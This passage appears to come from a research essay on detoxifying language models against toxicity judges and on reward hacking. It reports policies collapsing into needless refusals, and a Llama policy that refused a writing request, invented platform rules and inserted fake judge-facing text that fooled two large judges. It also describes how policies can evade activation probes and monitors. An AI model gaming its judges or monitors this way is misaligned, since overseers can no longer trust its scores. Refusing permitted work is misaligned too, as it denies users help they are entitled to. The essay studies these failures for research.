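There is evidence that detoxification has done this kind of damage, though it comes from older models and mostly from methods other than reinforcement learning. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that the methods of the time made language models less useful and more fragile when handling the language of marginalized groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) also found poorer coverage of these groups and their dialects. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*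 (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) reviews both studies and reports that stronger detoxification made the bias worse. One would expect this if the classifiers behind these methods were the source of the bias.

Faal and colleagues developed Reinforce-Detoxify to reduce this harm within reinforcement learning by changing the judge rather than the training algorithm. Their reward model is a single network that learns several related labeling tasks at once from about 1.8 million human-labeled comments, which Jigsaw released for the study of unintended bias. This training is meant to make the network rely less on the presence of an identity term alone when it predicts toxicity.

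The policy was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the training prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, the method compares the reward for a sampled continuation with the reward for the continuation the policy writes when it always picks the most likely token. A KL penalty keeps the text fluent. The test of how the policy handled social identities used prompts from BOLD, a set of about 23,000 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and similar subjects.

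Reinforce-Detoxify reportedly reduced toxicity more than earlier methods did on automatic measures, including on prompts about social identities. This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite show whether the model avoids those subjects. A continuation that changes the subject as soon as the prompt names a religion would also get a low toxicity score. If the automatic measure shares some of the old bias about identity terms, it may even score that change of subject as an improvement.

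### Reward hacking or an incomplete objective?

Whether these outcomes count as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted, and researchers use different names for them. Kim and colleagues call the collapse into refusals reward hacking. Bai and colleagues use the term "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Kundu and colleagues describe their evasive policy as over-trained, and the Qwen team calls blanket refusal degenerate behavior.

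There is a strong case for calling the football model's behavior reward hacking. Its developers were trying to build a useful assistant, but its reward rose to the maximum while it became useless for ordinary questions. Whether the judge technically made a mistake makes no difference to a user who gets a refusal.

The guard-only run looks more like the result of an incomplete objective than reward hacking. The Qwen team stated that safety was this reward's sole objective, and the policy achieved it according to both second judges.

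For a developer, what to call the problem matters less than whether a more accurate judge would solve it. Replacing Qwen3Guard with a better guard model would not have made the guard-only policy answer more often.

For avoided subjects, correcting the judge's bias usually helps more than adding a helpfulness score. The judge was wrong about the wedding speech, and correcting its bias removes the incentive to leave the word out. A helpfulness score would help only if it dropped noticeably when a draft left out something that mattered to the couple. Many raters would probably not notice the omission, because the draft reads well without it.

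## Checking the result with other judges and human raters

A policy's reward can rise without the policy becoming less toxic, so researchers score the finished policy with a second judge that wasn't used to give reward in training, or ask people to rate its replies. These checks are easy to misread because successful training makes toxic replies rare, and most of the replies that even a good judge flags are then false alarms.

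### Flagged replies and passed replies

Suppose a judge flags 80% of toxic replies and 2% of harmless ones, and 10% of a policy's replies are toxic before training. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags 800 toxic ones and 180 harmless ones, so about 82% of the flagged replies are toxic.

Training then cuts the toxic share to 0.5% without any hacking, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge flags 40 of the 50 toxic replies and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only about 17% of those flagged are toxic. Anyone who reads the flagged replies will find mostly false alarms and may wrongly suspect that the policy has learned to confuse the judge.

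The judge now flags about 2.4% of all replies. It would flag the same share if training had gone much worse and 5% of replies were toxic, but the judge detected only 10% of those because the policy had switched from open insults to sneers.

| Out of 10,000 replies | Before training | Toxicity really fell | Policy evades the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged | 980 | 239 | 240 |
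| Toxic share of flagged replies | 82% | 17% | 21% |
| Toxic replies that the judge passed | 200 | 10 | 450 |
| Toxic share of passed replies | 2.2% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

The flag rate can't distinguish the last two columns, and reading the flagged replies hardly helps, because only the passed replies differ clearly. If the policy had evaded the judge, a reader checking a random sample of 100 passed replies would find four or five toxic ones on average, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. If toxicity had really fallen, the reader would most likely find none.

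Finding no toxic replies in a sample rules out only fairly common misses by the judge. If human raters read n replies that the judge passed and find none toxic, they can be about 95% confident that the toxic share of passed replies is below 3/n. That limit is 1% for 300 replies and 0.1% for 3,000.

The flag rate can also understate a success. In the good case, toxicity fell twentyfold, but the flag rate fell only fourfold because false alarms kept it from dropping below about 2%.

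### A human check from 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of the same text. The study used old models and no reinforcement learning, so it can't show how PPO or GRPO training affects the accuracy of a judge's scores, but it does show what a check by human raters can and can't reveal.

They started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. To make it less toxic, they first removed every page that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages. They also tried filtering the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, the filter kept the lowest-scoring one. Finally,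 they tried PPLM, an earlier method that steers a model's internal activations while it writes, towards text that a small classifier predicts to be non-toxic.

Of these, the output filter is the most similar to reinforcement learning, since it favors continuations that a judge scores well. But with four attempts it can at most quadruple the probability of any continuation, which limits the KL divergence to about 1.4 and leaves little room for exploiting the classifier.

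The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt got a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and steering | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Combining all three methods lowered the same measure from 0.16 to 0.00 when the model wrote without a prompt. The researchers doubted that further improving scores so close to zero would mean anything, so they turned to human raters.

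The researchers prepared 300 samples for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The raters saw the prompt and its continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. They could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both kinds of "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the results. A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained hardly any high-scoring text, so they included more of it and weighted the ratings to compensate.

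The raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, giving the detoxified models lower average toxicity ratings than the standard model. Models with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human ratings too. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Individual high scores were much less reliable. After detoxification, human raters gave far lower toxicity ratings to continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, and the gap widened as the researchers applied stronger methods or combined several. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives, and many of these mentioned an identity. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

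### What the false alarms prove

The worked example shows that a real fall in toxicity can produce this pattern of false alarms with no change in the judge. If anything, we should expect most flagged replies to be false alarms when a method succeeds, though the example shows that this can also happen when a method fails. The false alarms alone therefore don't show whether the methods fooled Perspective.

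The false alarms show that lowering the score further was no longer useful. A developer who kept removing the text still above the threshold would mainly have removed harmless text, including text about gay people. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether further reductions in the score would have lowered toxicity as people judge it.

Some false alarms came from the test procedure. The standard test cuts each continuation off after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, and the remaining fragment can look like a swear word. For the human study, the researchers used longer samples and removed incomplete sentences. They found that automatic scores and human ratings agreed better on longer text.

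The average human rating is better evidence against hacking, because it includes continuations with low toxicity scores and so could have exposed toxic text that the judge missed. But it isn't a very sensitive test, because the sample favored high-scoring text. That left fewer ratings for the low-scoring text that made up most of the output, where a small share of veiled insults could have gone unnoticed.

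### What the raters could not notice

The raters also judged whether the text was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt. The detoxified models differed from the standard one by at most 4% on any of these, so by this measure detoxification barely reduced the quality of the text.

The results were less favorable when the researchers measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts existing text. The strictest training filter raised the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to roughly that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

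Filtering the training data hurt the models most on text about or by marginalized groups. The standard model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss under the standard model and the largest increase after filtering. The standard model was already worse at tweets in African-American English than at tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

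People who rate one continuation at a time can't detect that a model rarely writes about women, because its sentences about other things are still grammatical. Average loss can miss it too. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts texts about female actors only 1% of the time and always accepts everything else. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.046, which would be easy to overlook next to a loss of 3.41. The model would write about these women up to a hundred times less often, which a count of mentions would show.

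Human raters also did not confirm a gap between dialects that appeared in Perspective's scores. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the standard model produced at least one continuation with a high Perspective score for 72% of the tweets in African-American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English. After strict filtering, the figures were still 22% and 14%. Human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. With only 100 samples per setting, the averages after filtering are too uncertain to rank the dialects, but the human ratings showed no sign of the large gap in Perspective's scores.

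### Four judges for one policy

Human rating is slow and exposes raters to abusive text, so many researchers check results with a second judge instead. *ZYN* (2023) trained two small models with PPO, using Flan-T5 as the judge and prompting it with the question "Does this text contain toxic speech?" Toxicity also fell according to two hate-speech classifiers that were not used in the reward. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) used a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier for the reward and Perspective to check the result. Perspective's toxicity score for Falcon 7B, a model tuned for chat, fell only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08 on one set of prompts and from 0.14 to 0.13 on a harder set. Fine-tuning on examples of calm replies to hate speech, without reinforcement learning or a judge, did at least as well, reaching 0.08 and 0.11.

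In a more recent test with four judges, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Dr. Post-Training*) trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021, with PPO and a KL penalty. They prompted the model with the first 10 to 15 tokens of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, and it wrote up to 30 tokens for each. The reward came from a RoBERTa hate speech classifier, one of the two classifiers that *ZYN* had used for checking.

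The study mainly compared ways of choosing which continuations to learn from. Standard PPO learns from all of them. The alternatives estimate whether learning from a continuation would raise or lower the expected reward, and drop those that would lower it. One method, IIF, makes this selection once per round of training. Two others, developed or adapted in the study, repeat it for every small batch, either for the whole model at once or separately for each layer. All three raised the reward faster than standard PPO. The layer-by-layer version matched the reward standard PPO had after 80 steps in about a fifth as many steps.

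The experiment is a useful test for reward hacking because some policies earned more reward from the same judge than others. If they had done so by exploiting the judge, other judges should have measured little improvement, or even more toxicity.

After training, the researchers generated new continuations of 500 held-out prompts and scored them with the reward model, two English toxicity classifiers and a hate-speech classifier from DaNLP, a project for processing Danish text. The Danish classifier is an odd choice for English text, but it comes from an official example for the training software, and *RL-IF* (2026) uses it in a very similar experiment, expressly to guard against reward hacking. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

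| Judge | Part in training | Toxicity with selection in every batch | Toxicity with IIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | Gave the reward | About a tenth of standard PPO's | Far below standard PPO's |
| DaNLP classifier | None | About a tenth | About a quarter |
| s-nlp toxicity classifier | None | About a tenth | About a tenth |
| toxic-bert | None | About a tenth | About a tenth |

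Hu and colleagues also plot the untuned model's toxicity for each judge, but they compare the training methods with one another rather than with that model. When they selected continuations by the PPO training loss instead of the expected reward, the alternatives ended with toxicity close to that of standard PPO under all four judges.

The policies probably did not hack the reward by finding a string or phrase that only the reward model wrongly scored as civil, because the other three judges' scores also showed a tenfold difference. The judges' results were less consistent for smaller differences. IIF scored clearly worse than the other two selection methods on the DaNLP classifier, but the English classifiers showed no difference beyond noise. A developer choosing between two similar policies may therefore get a different answer depending on the judge.

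The study had no human raters, so it is less clear that people would have found the text ten times less toxic. All four judges are small classifiers, and the two English ones were trained on the same Jigsaw comments. The runs were fairly short, at 110 PPO steps, so they give little evidence of what longer training against the same judge would do.

### Shared blind spots

A second judge is useful only if it catches toxic replies that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of toxic replies. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of toxic replies are missed by both. If both miss only veiled sneers, they miss the same 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. After training, the first judge misses most of the remaining toxic replies, and the second judge's recall on those it misses can be far lower than on an ordinary test set.

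Several judges can share a blind spot, meaning a type of bad reply that they all pass, because they learned from the same labels, because one learned from another, or because they are built on similar language models. Comparing their verdicts can't reveal a shared blind spot, since they all agree. When judges disagree, at least one is wrong or they apply different standards. For example, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B gave different safety scores to the policy trained against Qwen3Guard, and RoBERTa and GPT-4o differed over how much DSCD had helped.

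*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of reward hacking, though it concerns the general quality of answers rather than toxicity. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a large model in place of human raters. This "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. They trained some to output a score immediately and others, the reasoning judges, to write out their reasoning first, using the gold-standard judge's reasoning as examples.

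The researchers then used GRPO to train three small chatbots against these judges. With judges that did not reason, the training judge's score rose, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold score eventually fell, much as in the earlier over-optimisation experiments. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Anyone looking only at the two scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved reward hacking.

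The researchers read outputs from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. One user requested at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy's output was a refusal, with the explanation that platform rules did not allow it to write text. After the refusal came a line imitating the end of the response, a note that the refusal had been correct, and an invented set of rules prohibiting exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected.

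The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks. The researchers rewrote them several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been part of the experiment and compares pairs of answers in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, both much stronger models. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies trained from the other two chatbots did worse than the Llama policy.

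A further run used a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Its outputs restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request and mark down the other answer for not meeting them.

One explanation is that the reasoning judges had closely copied the gold judge, including its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained more reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges got high scores from them but not from the gold judge. Copying doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too. GPT-4.1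 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share training data, or language models in general may too readily accept text that looks like instructions.

The judges' agreement on ordinary answers did not predict reward hacking. Krippendorff's alpha with the gold judge, multiplied by 100, was 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 85.1 for its counterpart trained without the gold judge's reasoning. It was 87.8 for the largest judge without reasoning, yet policies trained against that judge got lower scores from the gold judge. A developer therefore can't tell from such figures whether two judges share a weakness that a policy could exploit.

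A small toxicity classifier does not follow instructions, so an invented rule wouldn't mislead it this way, though it might mislead a prompted judge. Toxicity judges are more likely to share a failure to detect veiled insults, which Perspective often missed in the ToxiGen test. Classifiers trained on similar comments, such as the two English ones in Hu's experiment, may well miss them too.

The Llama policy's trick worked on two large language models, but a person would have noticed it after reading one output. Sneers are harder to judge because raters disagree about them, but a few hundred human ratings of replies that the judge passed would still provide a check that another similar judge can't.

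### When the judge itself changes

Scores for the same text from the same policy can also fall because the scoring service has changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions. It announced some changes in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. With its original scores, from 2020 or earlier, RealToxicityPrompts contained 21,744 toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5). When the researchers rescored the prompts in February 2023, only 11,676 were toxic. They report a 49% fall, though these counts give 46%. The dataset's designers had chosen 25,000 full sentences for each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. After rescoring, the top quarter held about 5,200.

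If a researcher had scored an untrained model in 2020 and a trained one in 2023, much of the apparent improvement could have come from the update. This happened to published comparisons. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, originally had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Within months, the same continuations scored 23.6%, a relative fall of 29%. Most of the older methods in the comparison kept their relative positions, but UDDIA looked worse beside them than it had at publication.

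Model rankings changed too. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models as they came out and kept the old scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, only about six months after HELM started, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Rescoring only part of the data causes a subtler error. Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. If they sort the prompts by the judge's old scores but score the continuations with its new version, the "toxic" group will include many prompts that the new version rates as mild. The models then look less toxic than they would if the same version had scored both.

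None of this shows which version was more accurate. The later one may have corrected false alarms, missed more toxicity, or both. Comparisons are safe if the same version scored every text, so Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest a fixed control set of texts. If the control set's scores change, the outputs of all the earlier models need rescoring.

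Hartmann and colleagues point out other limits on comparison. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 85 words), which the published documentation didn't mention. An insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's reply would therefore not have affected the score. Wu's snippets, at most 48 tokens long, would normally fit within this limit, but many chat replies would not. Scores also differed between languages. In one example, an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

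Perspective is still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February, so researchers who didn't already have access can't use it to check older results. Once it closes at the end of the year, nobody will be able to find out whether two published scores came from the same version.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to test how closely a replacement judge matches Perspective on those texts. A close match would not prove that the replacement is accurate, since it could have learned Perspective's errors too. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data and so inherits the notion of toxicity in that data. Using OpenAI's moderation service would bring back the problem of a judge that can change,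 because its "latest" label can point to a different model. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights and clear version numbers.

Perspective's closure does less harm to studies that published their models' outputs. Anyone can score those outputs and a new policy's replies with an open classifier whose weights stay fixed, and ask people to rate both sets under the same instructions. If a study published only its Perspective scores, those scores will remain comparable only with others from the same period.

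## What changes inside the model

Two models can write equally civil text even if one has lost the capacity to write insults and the other still has it but rarely uses it. A judge that scores only the replies can't distinguish these models, so some researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing each token. The main studies of this kind on toxicity used DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of texts, so applying their findings to reinforcement learning against a judge relies on analogy.

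### Toxic directions in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. At each token, the model computes a list of 1,024 numbers, x, which every layer adds to in turn. The final list determines the probabilities of the next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from its 4,096 neurons. Neuron i adds

mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

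Here kᵢ determines which values of x switch the neuron on, and vᵢ is the direction in which the neuron moves x. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones to zero or slightly below. Its output, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation.

The researchers located toxicity in these numbers by training a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. The probe learns a single direction and scores a text by how far the text's average activations lie along it. They trained the probe on 90% of 561,808 labeled Jigsaw comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose vᵢ were closest in direction to the probe. Several of these neurons made obscenities more likely, and another did the same for words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

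A probe can detect something that only correlates with toxicity, so Lee and colleagues checked whether the probe's direction affected the output. They subtracted it from the final x while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.6.

In the DPO training, the preferred texts were GPT-2's own continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The rejected texts were toxic continuations that the researchers produced by steering GPT-2 with the probe. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208.

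DPO hardly changed the weights. All of them had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic neurons still promoted toxic words when active, but they were less active because small changes in earlier layers had moved their input, x, away from the values that activate them.

Most of the vectors vᵢ in the layers just before had moved in the opposite direction to x. This makes sense because most neurons are inactive at any moment, with an activation slightly below zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its vᵢ moves by −0.02 in some direction, its contribution moves by +0.002 in that direction, and many such small changes add up.

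Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity with a small edit to the weights, without retraining. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed the same as after DPO. This is good evidence that the model still had the capacity for toxic text. The similarity of the weights before and after DPO would have been weak evidence on its own, since DPO's small changes were enough to halve the toxicity score.

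### How much depends on the toxic neurons

A later paper that Lee co-wrote, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), disputes part of this explanation. The researchers applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then set selected neurons in each original model to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of the fall in toxicity.

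The table shows average toxicity scores from Detoxify. The last column gives the drop in score from changing the 256 most toxic neurons as a share of the drop from DPO.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
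| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. The researchers divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether vᵢ pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation had been positive or negative. Changing all four groups lowered the toxicity score to between 0.14 and 0.28, roughly matching or beating DPO.

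That match is less surprising given that the four groups contain more than half of all neurons and that the researchers selected them because they had moved away from toxicity. In a better test, which used no information about the activations after DPO, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on how vᵢ aligned with the probe. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, though the text overlapped somewhat less with real continuations.

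These results are consistent with the restoration experiment, because a small edit can bring toxicity back even if DPO reduced it mostly by another route. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose them. They infer this from how widely the shifts are spread, not from a test of such disruptions.

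Both papers suggest that the shifts are small and widespread because DPO, like reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, discourages large departures from the starting model. If so, PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty might also produce small, widespread shifts, while training without the penalty could produce larger and more concentrated ones. Neither paper tested these predictions.

Both analyses also treat toxicity mainly as one direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, they found that a neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another. The words closest to their probes' directions were mostly obscenities. The probes may therefore partly miss veiled insults, which many toxicity classifiers also miss.

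### Whether the capacity should disappear

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues regard masking as a serious weakness. They trained detoxified models a little further on toxic text. This raised the Perspective score of DPO-trained GPT-2 medium on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.224 to 0.357, almost halfway back to the original 0.513. Further training on harmless text instead raised it only to 0.237.

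The paper's own method, REPO, trains the model until a small classifier can no longer easily tell its activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. After the same further training on toxic text, the REPO model's toxicity score rose from 0.206 to 0.294, 29% of the way back to its original level. REPO's effect was therefore more durable than DPO's, but not permanent. Training on toxic text can also teach toxicity anew, so this partial relapse doesn't prove that the model had kept the capacity all along.

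Erasing toxicity may also be harder than erasing facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method for removing hazardous knowledge worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and that toxicity is distributed across layers.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) argues that detoxification should not erase a model's knowledge of toxic language. Its tests include questions about the history of a swear word and about why racial slurs are harmful, which a chatbot can answer only if it has that knowledge. I find this convincing for chatbots, which also have to recognize an insult to respond to it sensibly. A policy that has learned what its designers wanted may therefore still represent toxicity internally, so finding that representation is not a sign of reward hacking. How easily toxic output returns matters more to a developer who publishes the weights,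 because anyone can then train the model further.

### A probe as the judge

A probe can also supply the training signal. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared judges that take activations as input with one that takes text. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training and prompted it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a large dataset of online discussion comments.

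The judge was a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes. Each probe read the model's activations at layer 20, averaged over the reply, and was trained on 500 of the model's replies that the RoBERTa classifier had labeled. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The reply the judge rated least toxic was used as the preferred one, and the reply it rated most toxic as the rejected one. The model was then trained on these pairs with DPO.

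The researchers used two kinds of probe to test whether toxicity was still detectable after DPO. Neither kind had been used to choose the pairs. They fitted the held-out probes to the original model and the retrained probes, from scratch, to the model's activations after DPO. The table reports the AUC for each, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

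| Judge | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with the text classifier seems to have reduced toxicity most, but the same RoBERTa classifier also measured the toxicity of the final replies, which favors the model trained with it. The rates come from one training run per method and 100 test prompts, so each has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The difference between 11% and 15% could easily be chance, and even the fall from 23% to 15% is uncertain.

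The AUCs are probably noisy too, because few replies were toxic after training. With enough data, a retrained probe should do at least as well as one fitted to the old model, but the retrained probes did worse in every row, and much worse after training with the text classifier. They may have had too few toxic replies to learn from.

### How a policy could escape a probe

A policy trained against a probe can lower the probe's score by writing more civil replies, or by writing the same replies with different activations. In the second case, the replies are still insulting but the probe no longer detects it. This risk doesn't exist with a judge that reads only the text.

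Wehner and Fritz found little sign that DPO led the model to hide toxicity from the probes. The probes that had chosen the preference pairs still had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.987 after training. They suggest that probe-based DPO encourages the model to preserve the features the probe uses, because it has to distinguish preferred from rejected replies. But the probes scored the original model's replies before training, and DPO then used only the texts. This was a mild test of hiding, because nothing rewarded the model for changing its activations while keeping its text the same.

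The fine-tuning experiment applied more direct pressure by training the model to predict toxic comments while adding the probe's toxicity estimate to the training loss. Because the training signal passed through the probe into the model's activations, the model could reduce this penalty by changing its activations without becoming more civil. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, while retrained probes reached 0.973. This suggests that the activations shifted slightly away from what the original probe detected but still contained information about toxicity that a new probe could use.

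Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain that a probe's effect on the model depends on how the training signal uses its score. If the score serves only as a reward, the update makes some replies more likely and others less likely. If the signal also passes through the score, the update directly changes the activations for a given reply. Their reinforcement-learning experiments covered reward hacking and harmful content, not toxicity alone. The original probe stayed largely reliable when its score served only as a reward, but it became much worse at detecting reward hacking when the signal passed through the score, even though the hacking itself had decreased. Retrained linear probes recovered the information in most settings.

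A model may still learn to evade a probe when the probe's score is used only as a reward, since any change to the weights also changes the activations. Wehner and Fritz cite a study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning.

Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, where a retrained linear probe will find it. It can disappear from the layer, or it can remain in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, suppose harmless replies have the value 0 along some direction, while half of the toxic replies have +1 and half have −1. Both kinds average 0, so a linear probe can't separate them along that direction, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the concept has disappeared.

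### What a probe can reveal about the behavior

The clearest example of a gap between activations and output after reinforcement learning comes from a logic task. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used GRPO to train a 3B model to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A program checked the answers, but the reward function also gave credit for claiming that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model came to claim that nearly every statement follows.

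After training, a linear probe that the researchers had fitted beforehand could still distinguish between statements that follow and statements that don't, but it needed a new cutoff because its scores had shifted. With the original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the statements that don't follow as following, in line with the model's answers.

A similar result for toxicity would be useful. If a text judge passed both sneers and courteous replies, but the policy's activations reliably separated them, a developer could use a probe to pick out replies for people to read. The activations would then carry information that the judge misses, but this would not show that the policy was trying to fool the judge, since a model can represent the difference between two kinds of reply without using it to choose between them.

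A low toxicity score from a probe is harder to interpret because the reply may be civil, the probe may never have learned to detect that kind of insult, or training may have changed how the model represents it. Retraining the probe helps only in the last case, and only if the probe can detect the new representation.

Wehner and Fritz trained their probes on RoBERTa's labels, so an AUC of 0.994 means the probes agree closely with RoBERTa, but not necessarily with people, and they may repeat its mistakes. The researchers say they can't tell whether their method removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the replies.

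## Making the judge harder to exploit

Developers can limit how strongly training optimizes a policy for the judge's score, or they can reduce the number of exploitable errors the judge makes. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on helpfulness, mathematics or code rather than toxicity, so it is partly guesswork how well they would work against missed toxicity, empty politeness and needless avoidance.

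### Limits on the policy

The KL penalty is the simplest safeguard, since most training programs already include it. Gao and colleagues found that it only made the policy stop moving sooner, but stopping sooner can be useful. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, against a reward model trained on preferences to judge general helpfulness. When they raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward fell, but a second judge, DeepSeek-V3, more often preferred the policy's replies to the starting model's.

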